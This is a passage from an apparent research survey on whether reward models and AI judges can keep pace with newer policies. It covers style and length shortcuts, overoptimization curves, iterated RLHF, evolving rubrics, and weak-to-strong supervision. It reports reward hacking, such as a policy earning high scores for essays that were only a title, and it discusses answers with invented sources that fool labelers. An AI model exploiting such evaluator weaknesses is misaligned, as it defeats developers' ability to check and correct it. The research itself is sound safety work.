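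An evaluator can reasonably judge an answer by how well its author usually does, as long as the authors stay the same. A sixth model has no track record yet. If it learned partly from the fifth model's outputs, it may write like the fifth and get similar scores, whether or not it deserves them. If it doesn't write much like any of the five, its scores depend on which one it happens to resemble most. A new style is therefore a shift for the evaluator even when the new model's answers are no better, worse or more deceptive than those of the earlier models.

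Other studies have found the same sensitivity in finished reward models. *CHARM* (2025) averaged five reward models' scores for a range of language models and compared them with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models. Language models with higher ratings mostly received higher scores, but some scored higher than their ratings justified. In a test with 977 prompts and eight models, *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favored responses from the language model they were built on.

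An author's reputation also can't help a reward model compare two answers by the same author, which is the comparison it has to make while a policy trains. Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models did worse on such pairs, even on pairs from their training data. The single-model pairs in the shelf-life study removed this shortcut, which may partly explain why the judges' scores were so low. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend testing reward models on responses from models held out of training, which should be the minimum for an evaluator meant for future models.

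### How the score is computed

What an evaluator learns from the same labels also depends on how it produces its score. An ordinary, or explicit, reward model applies a scoring head to its representation of the whole answer, h. An implicit reward model, the kind that DPO trains, uses the probability that a language model gives to the answer:

explicit score = u · h(x, y)

implicit score = β × log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

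Here u is the list of weights in the scoring head, π is the language model after training, π₀ is the same model before training, and β is a constant. Both kinds can start from the same language model and use the same pairs and loss.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested explicit and implicit reward models on a very simple task. They wrote four answers that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained the models to prefer agreement. Both kinds ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases of those answers, the explicit models still scored 100%, while the implicit ones scored about 2%.

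The reason lies in how each score changes during training. One training step on a pair changes the explicit score of any other answer by an amount proportional to

h(other answer) · [h(preferred) − h(rejected)]

When training raises an explicit model's score for the preferred answer, the score of a paraphrase rises too if the model's representation captures meaning. An implicit model's score depends on the particular words. Probabilities for the next word have to add up to one, so making "yes" more likely can make "certainly" less likely, and training can lower a paraphrase's score when it should raise it. Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for one-word answers and fixed representations, in which the implicit model's accuracy stays at 50% on words it hasn't seen, while the explicit model can rank them correctly.

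They then trained both kinds on larger datasets, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The average percentages of pairs ranked correctly were:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same collection | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | Same answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
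| Mathematics | Same collection | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Another set of mathematics answers | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | General chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The fifth row is a clear case of evaluators that had learned surface signs. Implicit models with 97% accuracy fell to about chance on another set of answers in the same subject. Explicit models held up much better there, so the choice of design can remove some of the need to adapt, but not all of it. Explicit models lost almost 9 points when only the wording of chat answers changed, and they did worse than implicit ones when the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for that reversal open. Training on mathematics didn't help either kind judge chat.

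### Training against shortcuts

If the trouble comes from pairs that reward a shortcut, a developer can try to give those pairs less influence. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, do this with small edits. A program rewrites the preferred answer in a training pair to neutralize its formatting, wordiness, tone or stock phrases, while keeping its content. The current reward model then scores both versions against the rejected answer, and the pair's weight in the loss becomes

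weight = max(0.1, 1 − average change in score gap − penalty × share of edits that reverse the ranking)

Suppose the preferred answer scores 0.6 higher than the other answer, but 0.2 lower once its bullet points are removed. The gap changes by 0.8, which alone would cut the label's weight to 0.2, and the reversal cuts it further. The original label stays in the data, but the reward model learns less from it.

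Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on HelpSteer3 and tested them on RM-Bench, in which style favors the better answer in the easy pairs and the worse answer in the hard ones. The last two columns are simple calculations from their results:

| Reward model | Easy | Hard | Average of the two | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, ordinary training | 91.3 | 41.3 | 66.3 | 50.0 |
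| 4 billion parameters, DynaCF | 91.1 | 50.0 | 70.6 | 41.1 |
| 8 billion parameters, ordinary training | 90.3 | 49.8 | 70.1 | 40.5 |
| 8 billion parameters, DynaCF | 90.4 | 54.4 | 72.4 | 36.0 |

An evaluator that ignored style would have a gap near zero. DynaCF reduced the gap by less than a fifth for the smaller model and about a ninth for the larger one. It improved results on hard pairs with almost no loss on easy ones, but most of the dependence on style remained.

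When Liu and colleagues computed the weights once, before training, the smaller model scored 38.5% on hard pairs, worse than with no correction. The score rose in steps to 50.0% as they recomputed the weights more often. A reward model's shortcuts evidently change as it learns, so an earlier list of them may be a poor guide to correcting it now. The method also finds only the shortcuts that its rules can edit, and it has no rule for invented sources.

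### When the correction becomes a new sign

This evidence can be read as an argument for quick adaptation, since an evaluator that relies on surface signs will fail whenever a new model breaks the link between those signs and the standard. But it can also be a reason to doubt that adaptation would help, because adaptation is just more training on labeled pairs. If training on 100,000 pairs taught the evaluator a surface sign, training on 50 more will teach it another.

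Reward models' treatment of length provides some evidence that evaluators learn surface signs. Developers have known for years that reward models favor long answers, and they have selected training data to prevent it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested the result on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length (170 to 185 words on average) and a correct answer padded to about 480 words. An unbiased reward model should prefer either correct answer to the incorrect one equally often. An older reward model preferred the padded answer too often. Several of the newest ones sometimes chose the concise wrong answer over the padded correct one, which suggests that their developers' efforts to remove the length bias had partly reversed it.

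Fein and colleagues could correct this fault without retraining. They found the direction in the reward model's internal representation that separates padded from concise answers and removed it:

corrected h = h − (p · h) × p

where p is that direction, scaled to length 1. This narrowed the gap between padded and concise answers without lowering accuracy, and similar corrections worked for answers that express uncertainty. It didn't work well for flattery or for the writing styles of particular models. So the sign that a new model is most certain to change, its style, is also one of the hardest to remove.

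The first reading has evidence too, since six examples could redirect LLaMA-30B on most of the shifts tried. What an evaluator learns from the labels probably depends on which pairs a developer chooses. If the worse essay in every pair has more footnotes, the evaluator may learn only to penalize footnotes, as with the lengthened wrong answers in PreferenceHack. Balancing the pairs, so that the better essay has more footnotes as often as the worse one does, rules out that shortcut. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a similar remedy for ordinary training. After finding that evaluators chose the more structured of two responses 89.5% of the time, it added pairs in which an artificially exaggerated response loses. But developers have to know which sign to balance, and with a new model, finding that out may take longer than getting the labels.

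### Testing where sign and standard conflict

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest so far to a direct test. Its method prepares corrections in advance for surface signs such as length, formatting, confidence, flattery and emoji. When a new dataset arrives, it measures how strongly each sign affects the scores and applies the most relevant corrections, without any labels. In 89% of trials, it selected the same corrections from a hundred unlabeled examples as from the full dataset.

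The researchers then tested five reward models on pairs from Chatbot Arena in which style conflicts with people's preference. Adaptation without labels raised the models' average accuracy from 32.8% to 50.8%, a large gain, but three of the five still ranked fewer than half the pairs correctly. The method can correct only for signs that somebody has named in advance. It also treats a strong effect on the scores as unwanted, though confidence, for example, sometimes does go with being right. Because the test contains only conflicts, an evaluator could improve on it by reversing its preference for a sign.

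The test that withholds a whole kind of shift from training, such as invented sources, could settle this point with one change. After adapting to 16 or 64 labeled pairs of a new model's answers, the evaluator would judge two separate sets. In one, the better answer has more footnotes, and in the other, the worse answer does. All the answers come from the new model, so the evaluator can't use the author's style. Hypothetical results show what to look for:

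| What the evaluator uses after adapting | Accuracy when footnotes favor the better answer | Accuracy when footnotes favor the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| The old sign | 95 | 10 |
| The opposite sign | 10 | 95 |
| Neither footnotes nor sources | 60 | 60 |
| The standard | 90 | 90 |

Only the last row shows successful adaptation, but the second row would score highest on a test containing only conflicts. With 500 pairs in each set, the standard error is about 2 points, which is small enough to tell these cases apart.

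Researchers should run the test twice, choosing the labeled pairs differently each time. The first run would use the new model's answers as they come, as a developer who hadn't yet noticed the footnotes would. The second would balance the pairs so that footnotes appear equally often in the better and the worse answer. If the evaluator reaches the last row both times, it can learn the standard from a few labels. If it does so only with balanced pairs, a developer has to identify the misleading sign before a few labels will help.

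## Whether adaptation can keep pace with a model trained against the evaluator

Balancing the labeled pairs can remove one shortcut from an evaluator. But a policy trained on the evaluator's scores moves toward whatever else the evaluator overrates, which gives the developer a new fault to correct. The third disagreement among the four views is over whether any form of adaptation is fast enough to keep up with the policy.

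Meta-learning is at a particular disadvantage in a training loop, because the evaluator's own mistakes help determine the next task, so that task isn't drawn the same way as the practice tasks. Suppose an evaluator is accurate except that it gives its highest scores to the one answer in a thousand that cites a convincing but invented source. A random test set of 1,000 answers would contain about one such answer, so the evaluator would look nearly perfect. But a developer who samples 1,000 answers to a prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one will pick an answer with an invented source about 63% of the time (1 minus 0.999 to the power of 1,000).

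### The overoptimization curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this kind of selection affects true quality in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on pairs it had labeled, and treated its score as the true reward. They then optimized policies against the smaller models.

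The simplest way to optimize is best-of-n selection, which samples n answers and keeps the one that scores highest. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the resulting policy and the starting one. For best-of-n this divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, and the true reward closely followed

true reward = d × (α − β × d)

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the evaluator's errors reduce the gain. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

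With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true reward peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and is back to zero at d = 10. An evaluator adapts fast enough if the developer corrects it before the policy passes that peak. The developer can't see the peak in the evaluator's own scores, which go on rising. It is cheap to be early, though, since the policy already has three quarters of the possible gain at d = 2.5. (The numbers are only for illustration. Best-of-n would need about 200 billion answers to reach d = 5, while reinforcement learning moves a policy much farther.)

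Gao and colleagues trace the two constants to different kinds of error. Random errors make a high score partly a matter of luck. If these errors vary as much as true quality does, quality still rises, but only half as much as the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the later decline in quality mainly to the policy's drift away from the evaluator's training data.

A refresh should help with this second kind of error. For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve is d × (α − β × log d). If k successive reward models each guide the policy over an equal share of the distance, it becomes

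true reward = d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

By the same reasoning, the true reward at d = 10 in the best-of-n example rises from zero without a refresh to 5 with one refresh halfway and 7.5 with three evenly spaced refreshes. This assumes that each new reward model is as good around the current policy as the first was around the starting policy.

### What repeated rounds repair

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how well refreshing the reward model works over four rounds. In each round, they used a large reward model, in place of people, to label pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. They then trained a new, much smaller reward model on those labels and used its scores to train a 410-million-parameter policy for 6,000 steps.

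In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. In later rounds it stayed positive even at high divergence, provided that the policy went back to its original starting point each time. Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best. But a reward model trained only on the latest labels also did much better than the first one, although it had no more labels. Labels on the outputs of an optimized policy were evidently worth more than labels on the starting policy's outputs, which is good evidence for refreshing. (This comparison rests on four runs, and most of the others on eight.)

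Some overoptimization remained after four rounds with every method the researchers tried, and the gains leveled off after about three. Overoptimization in one round could also harm later rounds. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. When the policy was reset between rounds and labels were combined the same way, it improved every time. Averaging the weights of older and newer policies helped, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

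A late correction can repair the evaluator without repairing the policy. Resetting the policy avoids this by discarding its training so far, which wastes a lot of compute when training runs are long.

Wolf and colleagues also describe what it would mean for the loop to settle down. An evaluator with settings θ is stable if

θ = the settings with the lowest loss on outputs of the policy trained on θ

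Under certain conditions, repeated retraining reliably converges to an evaluator that further retraining would leave unchanged. One of these conditions is that a small change in the evaluator changes the policy's outputs only a little. Reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition, because a slightly different reward can favor a very different policy.

### How far one batch of labels goes

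A developer might hope to avoid all this by collecting far more labels at the start. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show how little that buys. In their simplified model, the gain in true reward is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the KL divergence the policy may use, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the labels by only 37%.

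Experiments with best-of-n selection gave the same slow growth. Across that range of M, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward for the smallest reward model, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. (A curve based on log M did almost as well, at 99.0%.)

The proof assumes that the developer chooses which pairs to label without knowing anything about their rewards. A refresh breaks this assumption because earlier labels have already pushed the policy toward certain outputs. Aouad and colleagues leave this case to future work, but the results from iterated training suggest that labels collected later can be more useful.

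### Rewriting the judge's instructions

Other methods correct the evaluator while the policy trains, usually without human input. *Toward Evaluative Thinking* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) introduces Meta Policy Optimization, in which one language model scores the policy's outputs by following a written prompt and another keeps revising that prompt. For essay writing, the second model revised the prompt every ten batches. It read a sample of recent essays with their scores, looked for scores that seemed wrong, drafted more detailed criteria and merged them into a new prompt.

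The corrections come from what the revising model has already learned and, for some tasks, from reference solutions. Kim and colleagues call this meta-learning, but the procedure does not train on earlier tasks to improve adaptation to later ones.

They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with each version of the judge's prompt and had GPT-4o compare the resulting essays. The Elo ratings, which are comparable only within a column, were:

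| Judge's prompt | 32-billion-parameter judge | 72-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|
| Revised during training | 1168 | 1244 |
| Simple prompt, fixed | 984 | 1111 |
| Expert's prompt, fixed | 1084 | 706 |
| Prompt refined beforehand with GPT-4o, fixed | 970 | 1050 |
| Policy before training | 794 | 889 |

The 706 marks a collapse in which the policy had learned to write a title and no essay, and the judge often gave this 4 or 5 points out of 5. Two repeat runs also failed. Title-only essays appeared in the runs with a changing prompt too, but the revisions stopped them. This is a clear case of an evaluator keeping pace with a policy, although a missing essay is much easier to notice than an invented source. The simple prompt shows that a fixed prompt doesn't always lead to collapse.

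On another task, reasoning about ethical dilemmas, the verdicts of an online community provide a more independent check because the reward did not use them. The policy agreed with the community 68.6% of the time when trained with a changing prompt and 63.8% with the simple fixed one. On summaries of legislation, the changing prompt led to more overlap with human-written summaries, but GPT-4o preferred the policy trained with the prompt that GPT-4o had helped refine, so a judge from outside the training loop is not necessarily independent.

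### Rubrics that follow the policy

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, and an output's score is roughly the share of the total weight that it earns. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, where the only criterion is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. An answer that does so gets full marks even if it is padded with an irrelevant fact about solubility. The paper's method compares answers from the current policy with answers from an earlier version, and a language model turns the differences into new criteria.

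They prove that the error in the direction of training is at most

(typical size of the policy's gradient) × (total weight of the missing criteria)

so each valid criterion added to the rubric lowers the limit. The method gained up to 8% over training with fixed rubrics, on measures that included human-written rubrics without any of the new criteria.

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, train a research agent that searches the web and writes long answers with citations. At every step, a language model writes new criteria after reading several of the agent's answers and the documents it found, so the criteria draw on information from outside the models. Over a long training run, the agent scored up to 2 points higher with these criteria than with rubrics written once from an initial web search, and the gap widened as training went on. Humans wrote or checked the benchmarks' rubrics,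 so the measure of quality was reasonably independent.

To limit computation, Shao and colleagues keep the criteria on which the current answers differ most and drop those on which they all score the same. If every answer invents a source, they drop a criterion against inventing sources. That criterion couldn't have guided that training step anyway, because this kind of training learns from differences between answers to the same prompt. But choosing criteria this way means that the method, like MetaRM, selects for a spread in the scores rather than a correct ranking.

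Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRS*, compared several of these approaches with the same data and the same number of sampled outputs. Their own system can change how criteria turn into scores as well as the criteria themselves, for instance by replacing a scale with a penalty. Every five training steps, an AI agent examines recent outputs, proposes repairs and tries them on the same past cases. It keeps the old system if no repair helps. Three outside language models rated the final policies, and an audit counted outputs that matched known patterns of reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the task intended):

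| Reward system | Writing quality | Hacked writing (%) | Role-play quality | Hacked role-play (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 54.9 | 7.7 | 60.9 | 6.1 |
| One fixed rubric for the task | 56.3 | 13.8 | 59.9 | 7.4 |
| A fixed rubric for each prompt | 56.5 | 14.7 | 60.0 | 8.5 |
| Shao and colleagues' method | 56.2 | 11.0 | 59.6 | 9.6 |
| Rubrics built from comparisons | 56.4 | 10.1 | 58.6 | 8.8 |
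| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5 | 65.7 | 5.3 |

On role-play, every method except EvoRS left the policy worse than before training. Revising only the criteria was evidently not enough, and even within EvoRS it scored just 61.2. The differences in writing quality are small.

Li and colleagues also used EvoRS's final reward system from the start of a new run, and role-play quality reached only 60.6. They conclude that no comprehensive fixed system can stay reliable. One such system is too little evidence for that, but the result does suggest that a correction has to come at the right time. In another variation, the agent could no longer consult its record of earlier repairs, and role-play quality fell by 3.3 points and writing quality by 0.1. So the agent did get better at adapting with practice, at least on one task and within one run.

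### Training the policy and the judge together

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *URPO*, use a single model as both policy and judge. Some training examples ask it to rank answers that already have a known order, and it earns a reward of

(pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / (all pairs)

Some training examples ask the model to answer an open-ended instruction several times and score its own answers, and those scores serve as the reward. Others are mathematics and programming problems with checkable solutions. The judge therefore improves along with the policy, but its corrections come from existing preference data and answer keys, and nobody labels the model's new open-ended answers.

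The combined model scored 85.2 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for a separately trained judge. It also scored higher on competition mathematics (16.5 against 12.1), an independent measure of the policy. But RewardBench is a fixed set of pairs, so a higher score there doesn't show that the model judges its own latest answers correctly.

A model that trains on its own judgments can stall if it gets no outside information. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, by Wu, Yuan and colleagues, reports that earlier self-rewarding models quickly stopped improving because training mostly improved their answers and not their judgment. Its solution is to have the model judge its own judgments too. *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) describes a safer method, which retrains the reward model on judgments that are consistent with known outcomes.

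Adversarial training searches for outputs that defeat the evaluator and trains the evaluator on them. *EvoRubrics* (2026) adapts this idea to rubrics by training a rubric writer and a policy against each other. The policy's reward for an answer is the answer's average score over several independently written rubrics, so a flaw in any one rubric affects the reward less.

### What the policy's search can find

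Training a model against an evaluator may be the best available way to prepare the evaluator, because it can supply variation that past models' outputs lack. If invented sources score well, a policy trained on the evaluator's scores will start inventing them, and a few labels can then correct the evaluator's error. Successive rounds could even serve as training tasks for meta-learning, with the evaluator adapting to labels from one round and being tested on the next. None of these studies trained an evaluator that way.

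This argument is weakened because the search finds only failures the current policy can produce. Rezaei and colleagues' method has this limit by design, since they tell the language model to base each new criterion on one of the two answers and not on its own knowledge. A more capable policy may fail in ways a weaker one could not. Gao and colleagues did find that a 6-billion-parameter policy overoptimized no more than one with 1.2 billion, but they tested only those two sizes. They also warn that their curves may no longer hold once policies can actively manipulate an evaluator.

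A check before training can easily miss a rare flaw that becomes common after training, even if the policy can already produce it. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a certain flaw, and a developer checks eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts. There is a 45% chance that none of the 8,000 answers has the flaw. If the evaluator scores flawed answers 1 point above all others and the KL penalty has a strength of 0.1, the policy with the best score after the penalty multiplies the odds of a flawed answer by exp(10), or about 22,000. Flawed answers then make up about 69% of its output. The developer therefore has to keep checking while the policy trains.

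### A test under training pressure

To settle this point, researchers would give several evaluators the same number of labels and train a separate copy of one policy on each evaluator's scores. With a budget of 4,000 labels, the evaluators could be:

- an ordinary reward model that gets all 4,000 labels at the start
- the same model, but with 1,000 labels on the current policy's outputs in each of four rounds
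- a meta-trained reward model that gets its labels on the same schedule
- a reward model that gets all its labels at the start and then adapts to unlabeled outputs, as MetaRM and R2M do

All four should start from the same pretrained model and have access to the same labeled outputs of earlier policies.

True quality has to be measured by people or with answer keys withheld from the evaluators, and researchers should not use this measure to choose settings or decide when to stop training. Another language model would be cheaper but might share the evaluators' blind spots. Researchers should also read the outputs themselves. In one experiment in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the policy did well on the study's reference measure even though 94% of its outputs opened with the same line.

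At regular intervals, the researchers would measure the policy's true quality and each evaluator's accuracy on new pairs from that policy. They would need many runs, because differences in peak quality may be small. By Aouad and colleagues' formula, doubling a fixed set of 4,000 labels raises the limit on the gain by only about 4%. The researchers would learn more by varying the label budget to find how many labels each evaluator needs for the policy to reach a given quality.

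If the meta-trained evaluator needs fewer labels than the ordinary refreshed one in all four rounds, it has learned from practice to keep up with the policy. If it needs just as many by the third or fourth round, the policy's behavior has probably become unlike anything in the practice data. And if the evaluator without new labels does as well as the refreshed ones, developers can skip the new labeling. The researchers should then repeat the comparison with a policy more capable than any in the practice data, since it might produce failures that the weaker ones couldn't.

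## Who can supply correct labels when the model surpasses its evaluators

Almost every experiment so far had a reliable source of labels, such as an answer key, a larger reward model standing in for people, or people who could understand what they were judging. If the company's sixth model reasons better than the people who check it, some of their labels will be wrong. This is the fourth point on which the views differ. People who favor fresh labels have to explain where correct ones will come from. So do people who favor few-shot adaptation, though they need fewer. People who favor broad pretraining can reply that the evaluator may already contain more knowledge than its labelers have, so the labels only have to show what the labelers care about.

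### What a majority of labelers can settle

Suppose 21 people independently answer one yes-or-no question, such as whether an essay's argument holds up, and the developer takes the majority answer. If each person is right with probability p, then

P(majority is right) = the sum over k = 11 to 21 of [21! / (k! × (21 − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)²¹⁻ᵏ

If 21 people label independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 83% of the time, and with 101 people that rises to about 98%. If each is right only 40% of the time, adding people makes the majority worse: it is right about 17% of the time with 21 people and about 2% with 101. Labelers could do worse than chance because a fluent argument with a hidden gap could easily mislead most readers, and training a policy on people's approval can reward such arguments.

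Agreement among the labelers doesn't show whether they are mostly right or mostly wrong. Two labelers who are each right 60% of the time agree on 52% of questions (0.6² + 0.4²), and so do two who are each right 40% of the time. Keeping only the questions on which three labelers agree raises label accuracy from 60% to 77% if they are mostly right, but lowers it from 40% to 23% if they are mostly wrong.

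When a label is wrong, an evaluator that adapts quickly also learns the mistake quickly. In the earlier example with three features, one correct label about real sources raised the evaluator's accuracy from 70% to about 83%. If an invented source had fooled the labeler, the same inner step would have set the weight on real sources to −0.25 instead of 0.25, and accuracy would have fallen to about 58%. An evaluator with a smaller step size would have lost less accuracy.

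Average accuracy can also hide where labelers fail. Suppose they are right on 70% of ordinary pairs but only 20% of pairs in which the worse answer relies on an invented source, and that a fifth of all pairs are of the second kind. Their average accuracy is again 60%. A majority vote of 21 labelers is right on about 97% of the ordinary pairs but only about 0.1% of the others, because voting removes most random mistakes but makes the shared mistake almost certain.

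### The limit on saving true labels

If correct labels are expensive, a developer might have an existing model judge most of the outputs and pay experts to label only a few. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that this saves little when the judge is no better than the model it evaluates.

They consider a developer who wants to know a model's average true score, where each output scores either 1 (for example, if it is correct) or 0. The judge gives its own verdict, also 1 or 0, on a huge number of outputs, and the developer has true scores for n more. Since the judge may be biased, the developer uses those n outputs to measure the bias and correct for it:

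estimate = judge's average on the unlabeled outputs + average of (true score − judge's verdict) on the n labeled outputs

A refined version gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method has a lower variance in this setting. The most it can save depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true scores:

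true labels needed with the judge / true labels needed without it ≥ 1 − ρ²

Their main theorem assumes that the judge agrees with the true scores at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right. Under these assumptions, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the developer needs at least half as many true labels as it would without the judge, however many verdicts the judge supplies.

Suppose a model answers correctly 90% of the time and a judge grades its answers correctly 90% of the time. If the judge catches every wrong answer, all its mistakes are rejections of right ones. It then rejects 20% of the answers, and half of those are right. A developer who would have needed 1,000 true labels without the judge still needs about 556 with it. If the judge is instead equally accurate on right and wrong answers, the developer needs about 610.

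High agreement with the truth doesn't guarantee that a judge saves labels. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a judge that approved 90% of its answers at random would agree with the truth 82% of the time, and its average would match the model's true score. But it would save no labels, because checking that it was unbiased would take as many labels as measuring the model directly.

The theorem assumes that the developer samples outputs at random and wants an unbiased estimate, and that the scores and verdicts are all yes or no. It also assumes that judging an output is about as hard as producing it, since otherwise the judge's agreement rate and the model's score aren't comparable. When the judge gives probabilities instead of verdicts, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for the bias-correcting method, but not for every unbiased one. That limit is looser for a better judge.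 A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could in principle cut the number of true labels needed to a quarter.

In tests on MT-Bench and the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, yes-or-no verdicts saved more than half the labels only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. In other cases, the savings were often considerably less than half.

The result concerns measuring a model, not training an evaluator, so a few labels might still be enough to adapt an evaluator. But it applies directly to checking whether the adaptation worked, because a second judge that checks an evaluator's verdicts does the same task as the evaluator. Unless the second judge is more accurate than the evaluator, using it could at best halve the number of labeled pairs needed to measure the evaluator's accuracy with a standard error of 1 point, from about 2,100 to about 1,050.

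Without true labels, a judge can rank better models lower. For example, a judge might answer yes-or-no questions itself and mark a model right whenever their answers match. If several newer models correctly answer every question the judge does, plus some it gets wrong, each additional correct answer contradicts the judge, so the best of these models gets the lowest score. Dorner and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-4, which answers 84% of MMLU correctly, grading artificially improved versions of another model's answers.

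The easiest way around the limit is to find something easier to check than to do. For example, looking up a cited book takes far less skill than writing a good history essay. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) offers another way, which is to test whether an update made a model worse instead of measuring how good the model is. Where the old and new versions agree, a label can't show a difference, so the method uses labels only where the two disagree. A judge can direct those labels toward suspicious cases. A biased or outdated judge wastes some labels but doesn't invalidate the result, as long as every disagreement has some minimum chance of being labeled and the developer decides which ones to label before seeing the answers.

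A developer could use this to compare a refreshed evaluator with the old one. If they give different verdicts on a tenth of the pairs, only that tenth needs labels. Somebody still has to label those pairs correctly, and they may be the hardest ones.

### Learning from weaker labelers

Another possibility is to accept that some labels are wrong and rely on the evaluator to learn something better than what its labelers know. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced the standard experiment on this, called weak-to-strong generalization, in 2023, and Le and colleagues followed the same design in their work on Representation Anchoring. The weak teacher stands in for people, and a copy of the strong student learns from true labels to show what was achievable. A common measure is

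share of the gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (copy with true labels − weak teacher)

where each term is an accuracy.

The student can outperform its teacher because fitting many labels works rather like a majority vote over similar examples. If 80% of pairs are ordinary and the rest contain invented sources, labelers who are right on 70% of the ordinary pairs and 20% of the others score 60% overall. A student that learns their most common label for each kind of pair ranks all the ordinary pairs correctly and all the others wrongly, so it scores 80%. It would seem to have succeeded, having recovered half the gap between the labelers and a perfect score, even though it always prefers invented sources.

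A strong student might avoid this if pretraining makes the true rule easier to learn than the teachers' mistakes. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops a theory of this for reward models. It assumes that the strong model has already learned in pretraining which directions matter for each task, so the weak labels only have to elicit what it learned. This assumption is plausible for flaws that people have often written about, but less so for behavior that a new policy developed during training.

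Experiments on reasoning also suggest that pretraining matters. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning with scarce data, noisy rewards or rewards computed without an answer key. Success depended largely on what the models had already learned and on whether their written reasoning supported their answers. Models whose training reward quickly stopped rising had mostly memorized, and fine-tuning them on worked reasoning before the reinforcement learning restored their ability to generalize. These models solved problems rather than judging answers, but an evaluator that fits its few labels very quickly may also have memorized them.

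Another approach is to train on only some of the weak labels. *DC-W2S* (2026) trains a reward model to check biology reasoning one step at a time, using only the examples that seem most useful from a noisy dataset.

Le and colleagues found that weak labels did little damage even without anchoring. On unfamiliar datasets, ordinary students trailed strong models trained on true labels by 6.37 points, and the weak labels accounted for only 1.15 of those points.

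But the teachers weren't very weak. Le and colleagues' figures imply that the strong model, when trained on true labels, beat its teacher by at most about 5 points on the teacher's own dataset, and by less than 1 point in four of the twelve cases. One student recovered 1,537.5% of a gap of less than a tenth of a point, but did worse than its teacher on a different dataset. Because the gaps are so small, these results are weak evidence about a model that has far surpassed the people judging it.

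In easy-to-hard generalization, people label only the outputs they can judge reliably, and the evaluator has to apply the same standard to harder ones. Clymer and colleagues' test on harder visual puzzles was an early example. The shelf-life study was effectively another, and its weak-trained judges lost only 3.6 points on average. However, both studies tested harder versions of a familiar task, not a new kind of fault such as invented sources.

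So a developer can collect unreliable labels on the outputs that matter, reliable labels on easier ones, or both. But an evaluator trained on unreliable labels may fit them best by preferring whatever fools the labelers, and a policy trained on that evaluator's scores would learn to produce it.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes sources of reward that don't require a person to judge each output. One is statistics about the model itself. If these measure how often its answers agree, they are another majority vote and fail in the same way when the model is usually wrong. Another is stored references, but these are no better than whoever wrote them, which eventually limits them as it does in POLAR. The most promising source is observable outcomes, such as whether a program runs or an experiment works, because people can see the result without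 being as capable as the model. But the outcome of medical or policy advice may take years to appear, and sometimes the outcome is the harm that the evaluator was supposed to prevent.

### When late corrections are good enough

Whether a late correction is good enough depends on how much damage a mistake can do in the meantime. Paul Christiano develops this argument in *low stakes alignment*. A situation is low-stakes if any small set of decisions matters little, so people care only about a system's average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. This requires, among other things, that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or take resources out of human control.

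Under these conditions, Christiano argues, developers don't need to prepare for new situations in advance. A system may behave badly for a while after something changes, but retraining on the new cases eventually corrects it, and the total cost stays small. The goal is for the system's total shortfall, compared with one that always does what people want, to be at most about

c × k × √T

where c is the most that one decision can cost, k is the delay before new data affect the system, counted in decisions, and T is the total number of decisions.

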